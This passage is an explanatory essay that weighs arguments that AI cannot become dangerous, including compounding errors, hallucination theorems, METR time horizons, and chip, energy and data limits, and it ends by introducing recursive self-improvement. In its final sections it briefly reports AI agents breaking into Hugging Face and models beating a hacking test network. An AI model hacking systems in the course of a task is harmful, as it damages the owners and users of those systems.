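Campero and colleagues similarly sort objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, the method it uses, or what it is made of. Only objections of the first kind imply that a digital machine will fail at some problem. Somebody who thinks consciousness needs living cells, for example, can consistently expect a machine without them to outperform every human hacker.

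In 2014, Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, for The New York Review of Books. He argued that a malicious machine would need real motives and that real motives require consciousness. He concluded that the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up to kill us by themselves is "not a real danger". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the central passage in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

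But Searle's own thought experiment undermines this. If a program can answer exactly like a Chinese speaker without understanding Chinese, then another program could presumably act exactly like a malicious hacker without any malice, and the victims would lose just as much. Searle even found it easy to imagine people programming robots to kill everyone in sight. His argument therefore rules out only that the machine intends the harm.

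Searle's argument also doesn't address the main worry of the people he was answering. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of an objective that doesn't quite match what people want. Bostrom had said in a footnote that whether a machine has "true intentionality", Searle's term for thoughts that are really about something, seemed irrelevant to his book's concerns. One could defend Searle's conclusion by arguing that a machine must be conscious to plan as well as people do. MIRI grants that nobody can rule this out yet, but it would be a claim about competence, which the Chinese room argument doesn't support.

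Danger therefore depends on competence, and a competent system that lacks understanding may be more dangerous than one that has it, because it may not detect that an instruction has gone wrong. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software made millions of automated trades in 2012. Nobody thinks the software understood money, but it cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

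## Compounding errors, hallucination and other limits claimed for language models

Since danger depends on competence, a sceptic might try to show that language models will always fail at long or difficult tasks. The best-known attempt was made in 2023 by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued that the way these models generate text dooms them to fail.

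### LeCun's formula

Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they choose each token in light of the tokens already written. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that this risk is the same at every step whatever happened before, and that nothing ever brings the answer back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

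With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the chance of success is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this chance halves about every 70 tokens when e is 0.01, and about every 700 when e is 0.001.

LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller. But in tweets copied onto a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely" and that a solution would require models that aren't autoregressive. So he was claiming a limit on autoregressive models, and he expected other designs to avoid it.

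The algebra is correct, but the argument also assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. LeCun's slide, which PPC Land quotes, states the independence assumption explicitly ("assuming independence of errors"). *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The second half matters more. If a system catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens rises from 0.00004 to about 0.90. Miranda suggests testing LeCun's formula against a model in which an answer that has gone off course has some probability r of returning at each step. If p is the probability of being on course now, the probability one step later is

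p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

Over time, the chance that the answer is on course settles at r/(r + e) instead of falling to zero. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.5, that chance is 98%, however long the answer gets. Miranda has not yet reported results. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be repaired.

Many others are not. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a developer can wrap a model in a program that checks each step and backtracks after a mistake. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. At ten tokens a line, an average of one irreparable error per million tokens would have given the proof about one chance in 10⁷⁴ of being correct. But Lean rejects invalid steps, and the writer can then try something else.

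Errors are also unevenly spread across tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes separate error rates for a few key tokens, which involve a real choice, and for the rest, which grammar and context largely determine. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others go wrong once in 100,000, the chance of a correct answer is about 81%.

Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can also raise the predicted risk. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes how an error that stays in the text may make later errors more likely. In its rough model, the risk at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the risk at the start and c measures the influence of earlier errors. If q is 0.01% and c is 0.01, the risk at step 500 is 1.4%. Nobody has fitted these numbers to data, but the pattern is familiar from chatbots that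 defend an early mistake.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a result about declining reliability over long outputs, but the result depends on a measure of error under which later tokens can never undo an earlier mistake. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, suggests that long reasoning degrades in any algorithmic system, as long-range forecasts of chaotic systems do, but calls the application to language models illustrative rather than empirical. It would also be odd if the claim held generally, since mathematicians have built on long chains of reasoning for centuries by checking them.

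### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Most of the tasks tested involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

If, by analogy with LeCun's formula, a model has the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of a task, then a time horizon of H hours implies that this chance is 1 − 2^(−1/H).

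| Date of estimate | Model | Time horizon | Implied chance of failing per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | 56% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 26% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 13% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 6% |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | 2.5% |

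METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2025 that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits METR's early results fairly well, which gives LeCun's argument some support. But the rate has kept falling, and nothing in the formula sets a minimum for it, so the argument becomes a bet about how low developers can push e.

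The failures also seem to depend more on the task than on random slips. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, with six runs per task. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. If every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would come out the same way all six times. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from particular things a model can't do, which better training may fix.

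The measure doesn't cover work with other people, and it favours tasks that a computer can grade. In January, METR (2026) warned that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon OpenAI finds for its own internal work.

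The exact horizons are uncertain even for the tasks METR does use. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more in the suite it introduced in January. The trend is less uncertain. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But multiplying the horizon by a given factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

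A 50% success rate is also far too low for many jobs. If the failure rate is constant, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Low reliability is a good reason not to put a model in charge of a hospital's records, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can often try again. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

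### Theorems about hallucination

A hallucination is a confident false output, such as an invented court case. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. Their proof is a diagonal argument, the kind that Turing used for the halting problem. Number all possible questions s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and number all language models h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Then define the truth, f, so that the right answer to each question differs from what the model with the same number answers:

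f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ)

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. The function f is computable because a program can work it out by running the models. If questions can have many possible answers, the true answer to question i can also be chosen to differ from the answers of all the first i models, and then every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

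This rules out a model that answers every question correctly whatever the truth is. But the proof defines the truth to contradict the models' answers, and real facts, such as those about court cases, aren't defined that way. As with the Ingenia theorem, a worst-case result doesn't show how hard real cases are. Infinitely many errors can also be rare enough to ignore, for instance if they all concern questions longer than anyone will ever ask. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, cites work by Suzuki and colleagues showing that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

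The diagonal argument also applies to people, if a computer could in theory reproduce their answers. Its definition of error also includes "I don't know", because that isn't the right answer. A model that always says "I don't know" would be useless, but it never hallucinates in the ordinary sense of the word.

A statistical argument comes closer to explaining the hallucinations that people actually meet. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that wrote only valid statements could serve as a judge, since one could check whether it was likely to write the statement in question. Writing is therefore at least as hard as judging, and they prove that, apart from some correction terms,

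error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody can judge them without having seen them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model trained only on that text to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier proved a similar minimum for calibrated models, as Karpowicz recounts. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% are true.

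These minimums don't apply to a system that may abstain. Kalai and colleagues say so themselves, and give the example of a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator that responds "I don't know" to everything else. They blame the persistence of hallucination partly on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or a blank, so that guessing always pays. Suppose a test instead deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

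p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is three points, and guessing pays only above 75% confidence.

Abstaining can greatly reduce errors in practice. OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, which is about two thirds fewer errors with only two percentage points fewer correct answers.

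Karpowicz's own theorem is about how a model combines the knowledge of its parts. When the parts compete over the same fact, no method of combining them can at once represent their knowledge truthfully, avoid adding unearned confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best answer. To illustrate, suppose two parts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the actual next word. Averaging these gives 0.5, which has a logarithmic loss (a standard penalty for misplaced confidence) of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, while the two parts' own losses average about 1.20. The combination has a lower loss than the average of its parts unless the parts agree, in which case the two are equal.

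That difference isn't a falsehood. Averaging the views of experts who disagree is often good forecasting, and Karpowicz states that the theorem doesn't prove the output wrong. The paper also describes managing the problem by checking whether an answer stays within what outside evidence supports. The check depends on the quality of that evidence, so a supported answer can still be false.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system that abstains to avoid false claims will still fail to solve some problems that people who trust it can solve. Suppose a system A judges whether programs always stop, may answer "don't know", and never makes a false claim. A program can be written that runs A on its own code. If A answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A can't answer that the program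 always stops, because that answer would be false. People who trust A to be accurate can therefore conclude that the program stops, although A can't give that answer itself.

Panigrahy and Sharan's result covers only systems that are never wrong and that people assume are never wrong. It doesn't apply to a system that errs once in a billion answers, or to a second system that trusts the first. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they don't claim that people can outdo every machine. An attacker trying to break into a network doesn't need an AI that is never wrong, because a hallucinated flaw usually leads only to a failed attempt.

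### How much a transformer computes per token

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text through a fixed number of layers, and the work within each layer happens in parallel. It therefore takes the same number of successive steps to produce the next token, however hard the question is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that if a transformer's numbers have modest precision, a circuit from the class TC⁰ can compute anything the transformer computes in a single pass. These circuits have a fixed number of stages, however long the input, and their number of components grows only polynomially with the input's length. Some components output the majority value of their inputs.

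Working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of rearrangements seems to require going through the list in order. Complexity theorists have shown that if TC⁰ circuits could do this for lists of any length, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class that contains it. Most of them think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists in one pass.

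The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the arrangement after each move, because it then needs only the last arrangement and the next instruction to work out the new one easily. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a 2024 paper that transformers allowed a polynomial number of written steps can, under some idealisations, solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. As with the universal approximation theorem, training may still fail to find suitable weights. But reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, use written steps in this way. For a model that can run code, writing a short program to move the cups is even easier.

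Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka apply a similar limit to agents in *Hallucination Stations* (2025). A transformer that represents each token as a list of d numbers needs on the order of N²d operations to process N tokens. Some tasks need more operations than that. The Sikkas argue that language models therefore can't carry out these tasks or check whether someone else has done them correctly. They conclude that agents will fail on tasks beyond a certain level of complexity.

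One of their examples is multiplying two n × n matrices by the textbook method, which takes about n³ steps. But a prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. Counting operations therefore doesn't rule this task out, although the fixed number of layers may. Another is verifying that a travelling salesman's route is the shortest possible. No known method does that quickly in every case, so people and ordinary software face the same obstacle.

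The larger problem is that the limit applies to one pass through the model, while an agent makes thousands of passes and can call other programs. Sikka and Sikka reply that the extra tokens reasoning models write are far too few for the hardest tasks. That reply depends on how many tokens models can write, which changes from year to year. Sikka and Sikka also acknowledge that developers are combining language models with more rigorous software to get around such limits.

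### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

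On easy versions, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium versions, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some level of difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

Part of the collapse has a simple explanation. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the researchers required every move to be right. LeCun's formula then gives these chances of success:

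| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A model that is nearly perfect at single moves would therefore seem to fail abruptly once a few disks are added. This doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after a handful of moves on the river puzzle, although it could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen few examples of longer river puzzles in training.

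Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later described it as a joke that had gone viral, and it contains mistakes, but two of its points are sound. Some of the larger river puzzles had no solution. Also, writing out all the moves for 15 disks takes more tokens than the models were allowed, though several models could write a short program that prints them. Token limits don't explain the failures at eight or ten disks, where the full list would have fitted easily. Gary Marcus defended Apple's conclusion, arguing that conventional software has solved the Tower of Hanoi for decades, so a system on its way to AGI should manage it too.

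Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how they gave each move to a fresh call of a small language model and repeated the call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Suppose each call is wrong 0.2% of the time, all wrong calls agree and the required lead is three. The chance of choosing a wrong move is then about 0.002³, or 8 in a billion, which gives a better than 99% chance of getting every move right. The result shows that models can carry out a very long plan, but it doesn't test whether they can devise one, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

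Apple tested models from a time when METR's time horizon was around an hour. Horizons are now up to 27 times as long, and a language model has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which required much more than following a known method. The experiment found real weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but it is poor evidence of a barrier.

Merrill and Sabharwal's results about a single pass will remain true, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 theorems about much simpler neural networks have. Builders responded to the limits of a single pass by adding written reasoning, tools, checkers and repeated attempts, and they can replace the transformer altogether, as LeCun recommends. Anyone who uses such a theorem to predict that AI will stay incompetent is betting that none of these changes will be enough.

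## The claim that chips, energy and data will run out

Written reasoning, tools and repeated attempts all use extra computing power, which requires chips and electricity, and training also requires data. A sceptic can therefore accept that no theorem rules out dangerous AI and still argue that developers will run out of the chips, electricity or data they need to build it.

### The physical minimum

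Physics does set a minimum energy for computing. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit applies only to erasing, so a computer that never discarded information could in theory use less, though nobody has built a practical one.

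Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train AI, does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit arithmetic operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, which is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The number of bits an operation erases depends on the circuit. If it is about 1,000, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the chip uses about 240,000 times as much. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 19 million kilowatt-hours on H100s running at full speed, compared with a minimum of 80 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric car's battery holds.

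Real chips won't get close to the minimum, partly because random heat motion would drown out such weak signals. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. To send a bit, a chip must charge a wire, which takes energy CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. With typical values of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and 0.7 volts, that is about 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre. Moving a 16-bit number one centimetre can therefore take 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, over 20 times as much as an arithmetic operation. Designers save energy by using each number many times once it has arrived. When a chip multiplies two n × n matrices, for example, each number takes part in n multiplications.

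The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human intelligence is physically possible on a thirty-fifth of the power of one H100 chip. Silicon may not be able to match this. In an online comment, tim_dettmers argues that a silicon structure as dense as the brain would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it even if they could cool it. But engineers don't have to match the brain's efficiency, because a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

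### Dettmers's argument

Tim Dettmers, who wrote that comment, is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods for running AI on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that people who expect AGI forget that computation is physical.

He defines AGI as AI that can do everything people can do, including economically useful physical work. He expects robots to fall short because data about the physical world costs too much to collect, and because many unsolved tasks, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, aren't worth automating.

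The rest of his argument is about computing power:

1. A computer has to bring data to the place where the arithmetic happens. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help less with moving data.
2. Steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources.
3. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, used to supply this growth by getting better. Their performance per cost peaked around 2018, and since then makers have mostly added features that work only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers.
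4. These features are almost used up, and gains from connecting chips more efficiently will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. The cost of progress is therefore now growing exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

He illustrates the first step with caches, the small memories on a processor. Larger caches use the same technology as smaller ones but are slower because signals travel farther. He says a chip could easily do 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could keep it supplied with data.

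The premises are of very different kinds.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Moving data takes time and energy | Physics |
| The transformer is close to the best design that physics allows | Engineering judgement |
| GPUs will no longer improve much for their cost | Engineering and price forecast |
| Steady progress takes exponentially more resources | Generalisation from past research |
| Further scaling will soon be unaffordable | Economic forecast |
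| The remaining physical tasks aren't worth automating | Economic judgement |

Only the first is a matter of physics, and it doesn't imply any particular ceiling on what AI can do. Dettmers tries to derive a ceiling by comparing computers with the brain. He argues that a pregnant woman's gut couldn't take in enough nutrients for a baby with a larger brain, so human intelligence has reached an energy limit, and that digital computers are close to the same limits. But a data centre's energy supply isn't limited by how much food one person can digest.

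### Are chips still improving?

Dettmers's claim about 2018 looks wrong, at least for arithmetic. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary source, puts the cost of a 32-bit operation in 2025 at 26% of its 2019 cost. Lower precision can't explain the drop, since both figures are for 32-bit operations. Dettmers could reply that cheap arithmetic is of little use if memory can't keep up.

His argument about precision is stronger. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers made training a large model 1.9 times as fast and tripled the peak speed at which a trained model can run. These are a vendor's figures, but even if they are right, this method will soon run out, because engineers have already gone from 16 bits to 4 and can halve the number only twice more before they reach a single bit.

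Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at the company Together AI and teaches at UC San Diego, replied to Dettmers with an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of the capacity of their existing hardware. Leading training runs perform only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips are capable of, and chips running trained models often achieve less than 10%. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 had trained on old hardware, so they didn't yet reflect the newest chips or clusters of more than 100,000 of them.

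This is a good answer to the claim that the limit is near, but the gains from using chips better are also limited. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give five times as much computing power, and nobody will reach 100%. If developers want three times as much computing power every year, a fivefold gain would meet that demand for about 18 months. Newer chips and larger clusters have to provide the rest.

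Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* According to the episode's description, Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that largely determine how much of a chip's computing power gets used. Dettmers was also enthusiastic about agents. That month he wrote that they should produce more than 90% of all code and text, and that an AI model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. He evidently thinks AI can be powerful without being AGI.

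### Running out of text

Training requires data as well as chips. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues predicted that language models would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

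The worry came from a rule of thumb. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and one gets the most out of a given amount of computing with roughly 20 tokens per weight. Substituting N = D/20 gives

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

where C is the total number of operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations then calls for about 18 trillion tokens, and 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run 270 times that size. So there is a real limit, but it depends on how large developers need to make their runs.

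*Will scaling work*, an online dialogue about the prospects for larger models, includes the argument that the world has 100,000 times too little data. According to this argument, using images, repeating the same text and slightly improving algorithms would give only one-off improvements, and getting models to learn from data they generate themselves would be very hard.

Dettmers later helped show that generated data can work. In another post from January 2026, he described how a team with 32 GPUs, later 96, trained agents to fix software. They gave a model correct code, told it there was a bug somewhere downstream of a particular function, and recorded what it did. The model would find something else to improve, such as a missing check or misleading documentation. With 51 types of bug to suggest, a program with 1,000 functions yields 51,000 exercises. After training on 7,000 recordings for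 a particular program, a smaller model was as good as the one that made them. But the method mainly transfers skill from one model to another, so it is weaker evidence that generated data can improve the best models.

Reinforcement learning is better evidence because it requires problems and a way of checking answers, but no human-written solutions. The model attempts a problem, a program or other checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

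One can see the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing the capability scores, which combine many benchmarks, of models whose pretraining went about equally well. The usual measure of pretraining is loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves") reports the figures he released. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so one can compare losses only within each company.

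| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. It also beat GPT-4.5, which was clearly better at predicting text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

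o1 and o3 are reasoning models, so they can also do better by using more computing power on each question. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that the capability scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived that year. The forecast that text will run out may still come true, since nobody has found a new supply of human writing, but it no longer implies that progress will stop when that happens.

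### Training in 2026

Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that these include some models that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the same thread points out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

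Runs of that size would need far less text and electricity than is available. By the rule of thumb above, they would need at most about 18 trillion tokens. A one-gigawatt data centre could supply the electricity for 10²⁶ operations in about four days, assuming H100s running at 20% of their capacity while drawing full power.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need only a sixth as much computing power to reach the same capability a year later. This makes it possible to work out roughly how much a halt in hardware progress would matter. The cost figures from EA Crux Project imply that a dollar bought about 1.25 times as many operations each year. With constant spending, the two trends together are worth a factor of 7.5 a year, and algorithms alone a factor of 6. If capability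 grows with the logarithm of resources, as Dettmers's second step suggests, the speed of progress without better chips would be

ln 6 / ln 7.5 ≈ 0.89

or 11% slower. If AI chips have really been improving twofold a year, the loss is 28%. Either way, progress slows but doesn't stop.

That calculation treats algorithms and hardware as independent, which they aren't. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in big ones. If runs stopped growing, some of the measured sixfold gain would disappear. Developers also need chips to try out ideas, generate data and serve customers, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A shortage could therefore also slow the search for better algorithms, including any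 search by AI systems themselves.

Dettmers's essay contains a similar tension. He observes that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached the frontier without huge resources, and warns that hardware will become a liability if software innovation improves AI more than scaling does. But that is also a reason to expect AI to keep improving after chips stop improving.

He had also suggested in a Twitter thread that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, but neither pretraining loss nor capability scores show one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's loss was 0.279 for its Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Loss is an imperfect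 guide to ability, and Jiqizhixin (机器之心) notes that capability scores haven't sped up nearly as much.

### Power and chips

Power supply is still growing fast. In its outlook for 2027, the research firm SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction, expects 50 gigawatts to be added in a single year, and says the shortage could shift from power to chips. Sixty gigawatts is about an eighth of average US electricity use, which is about 490 gigawatts.

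This growth can't last long. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forum discussion, estimates that Anthropic had over one gigawatt of power at the end of 2025, will have about three at the end of 2026 and could have ten a year later. If one company's power use kept tripling each year, it would reach 90 gigawatts at the end of 2029 and 270 a year later, more than half of what the United States uses now. Someone would have to secure the money, generators and grid connections well before then. The argument from scarcity is strongest as a reason to expect computing power to grow more slowly from around 2030, but it doesn't establish what AI will be able to do by then.

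### What would bear the forecast out

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* claims impossibility in its title, but its premises support a bet about when engineering progress will stall. In December 2025, Dettmers allowed for one or two more years of useful scaling. The bet would fail if scaling were still useful after the end of 2027, so progress in 2026 doesn't refute it.

The claim would have strong support by then if models trained with several times as much computing power as in 2026 were hardly better on new problems kept out of the training data. METR's time horizons offer a rough test. Their doubling time is now under four months, so it would be a dramatic change if it stayed above a year throughout the second half of 2027. The broader claim that AI is near a ceiling would also require reinforcement learning and better algorithms to stop producing gains.

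Even if chips stopped improving, AI would keep the dangerous capabilities it already has, and some models have already beaten AISI's hardest test network. Hacking doesn't require robots that can do physical work, and it may not require an unusually large training run either. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations had failed to cover that incident.

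Progress could also slow because developers choose to slow it. In November Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss. A plateau in 2027 would therefore support Dettmers's argument only if developers were still trying to go faster.

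## The claim that AI cannot rapidly improve itself

Better algorithms could keep AI improving even if chips stopped improving, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces those algorithms. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Some researchers expect this loop to produce years of progress in months, while others expect it to slow down.

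### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In current versions of the argument, a system only has to be good at AI research to start this loop.

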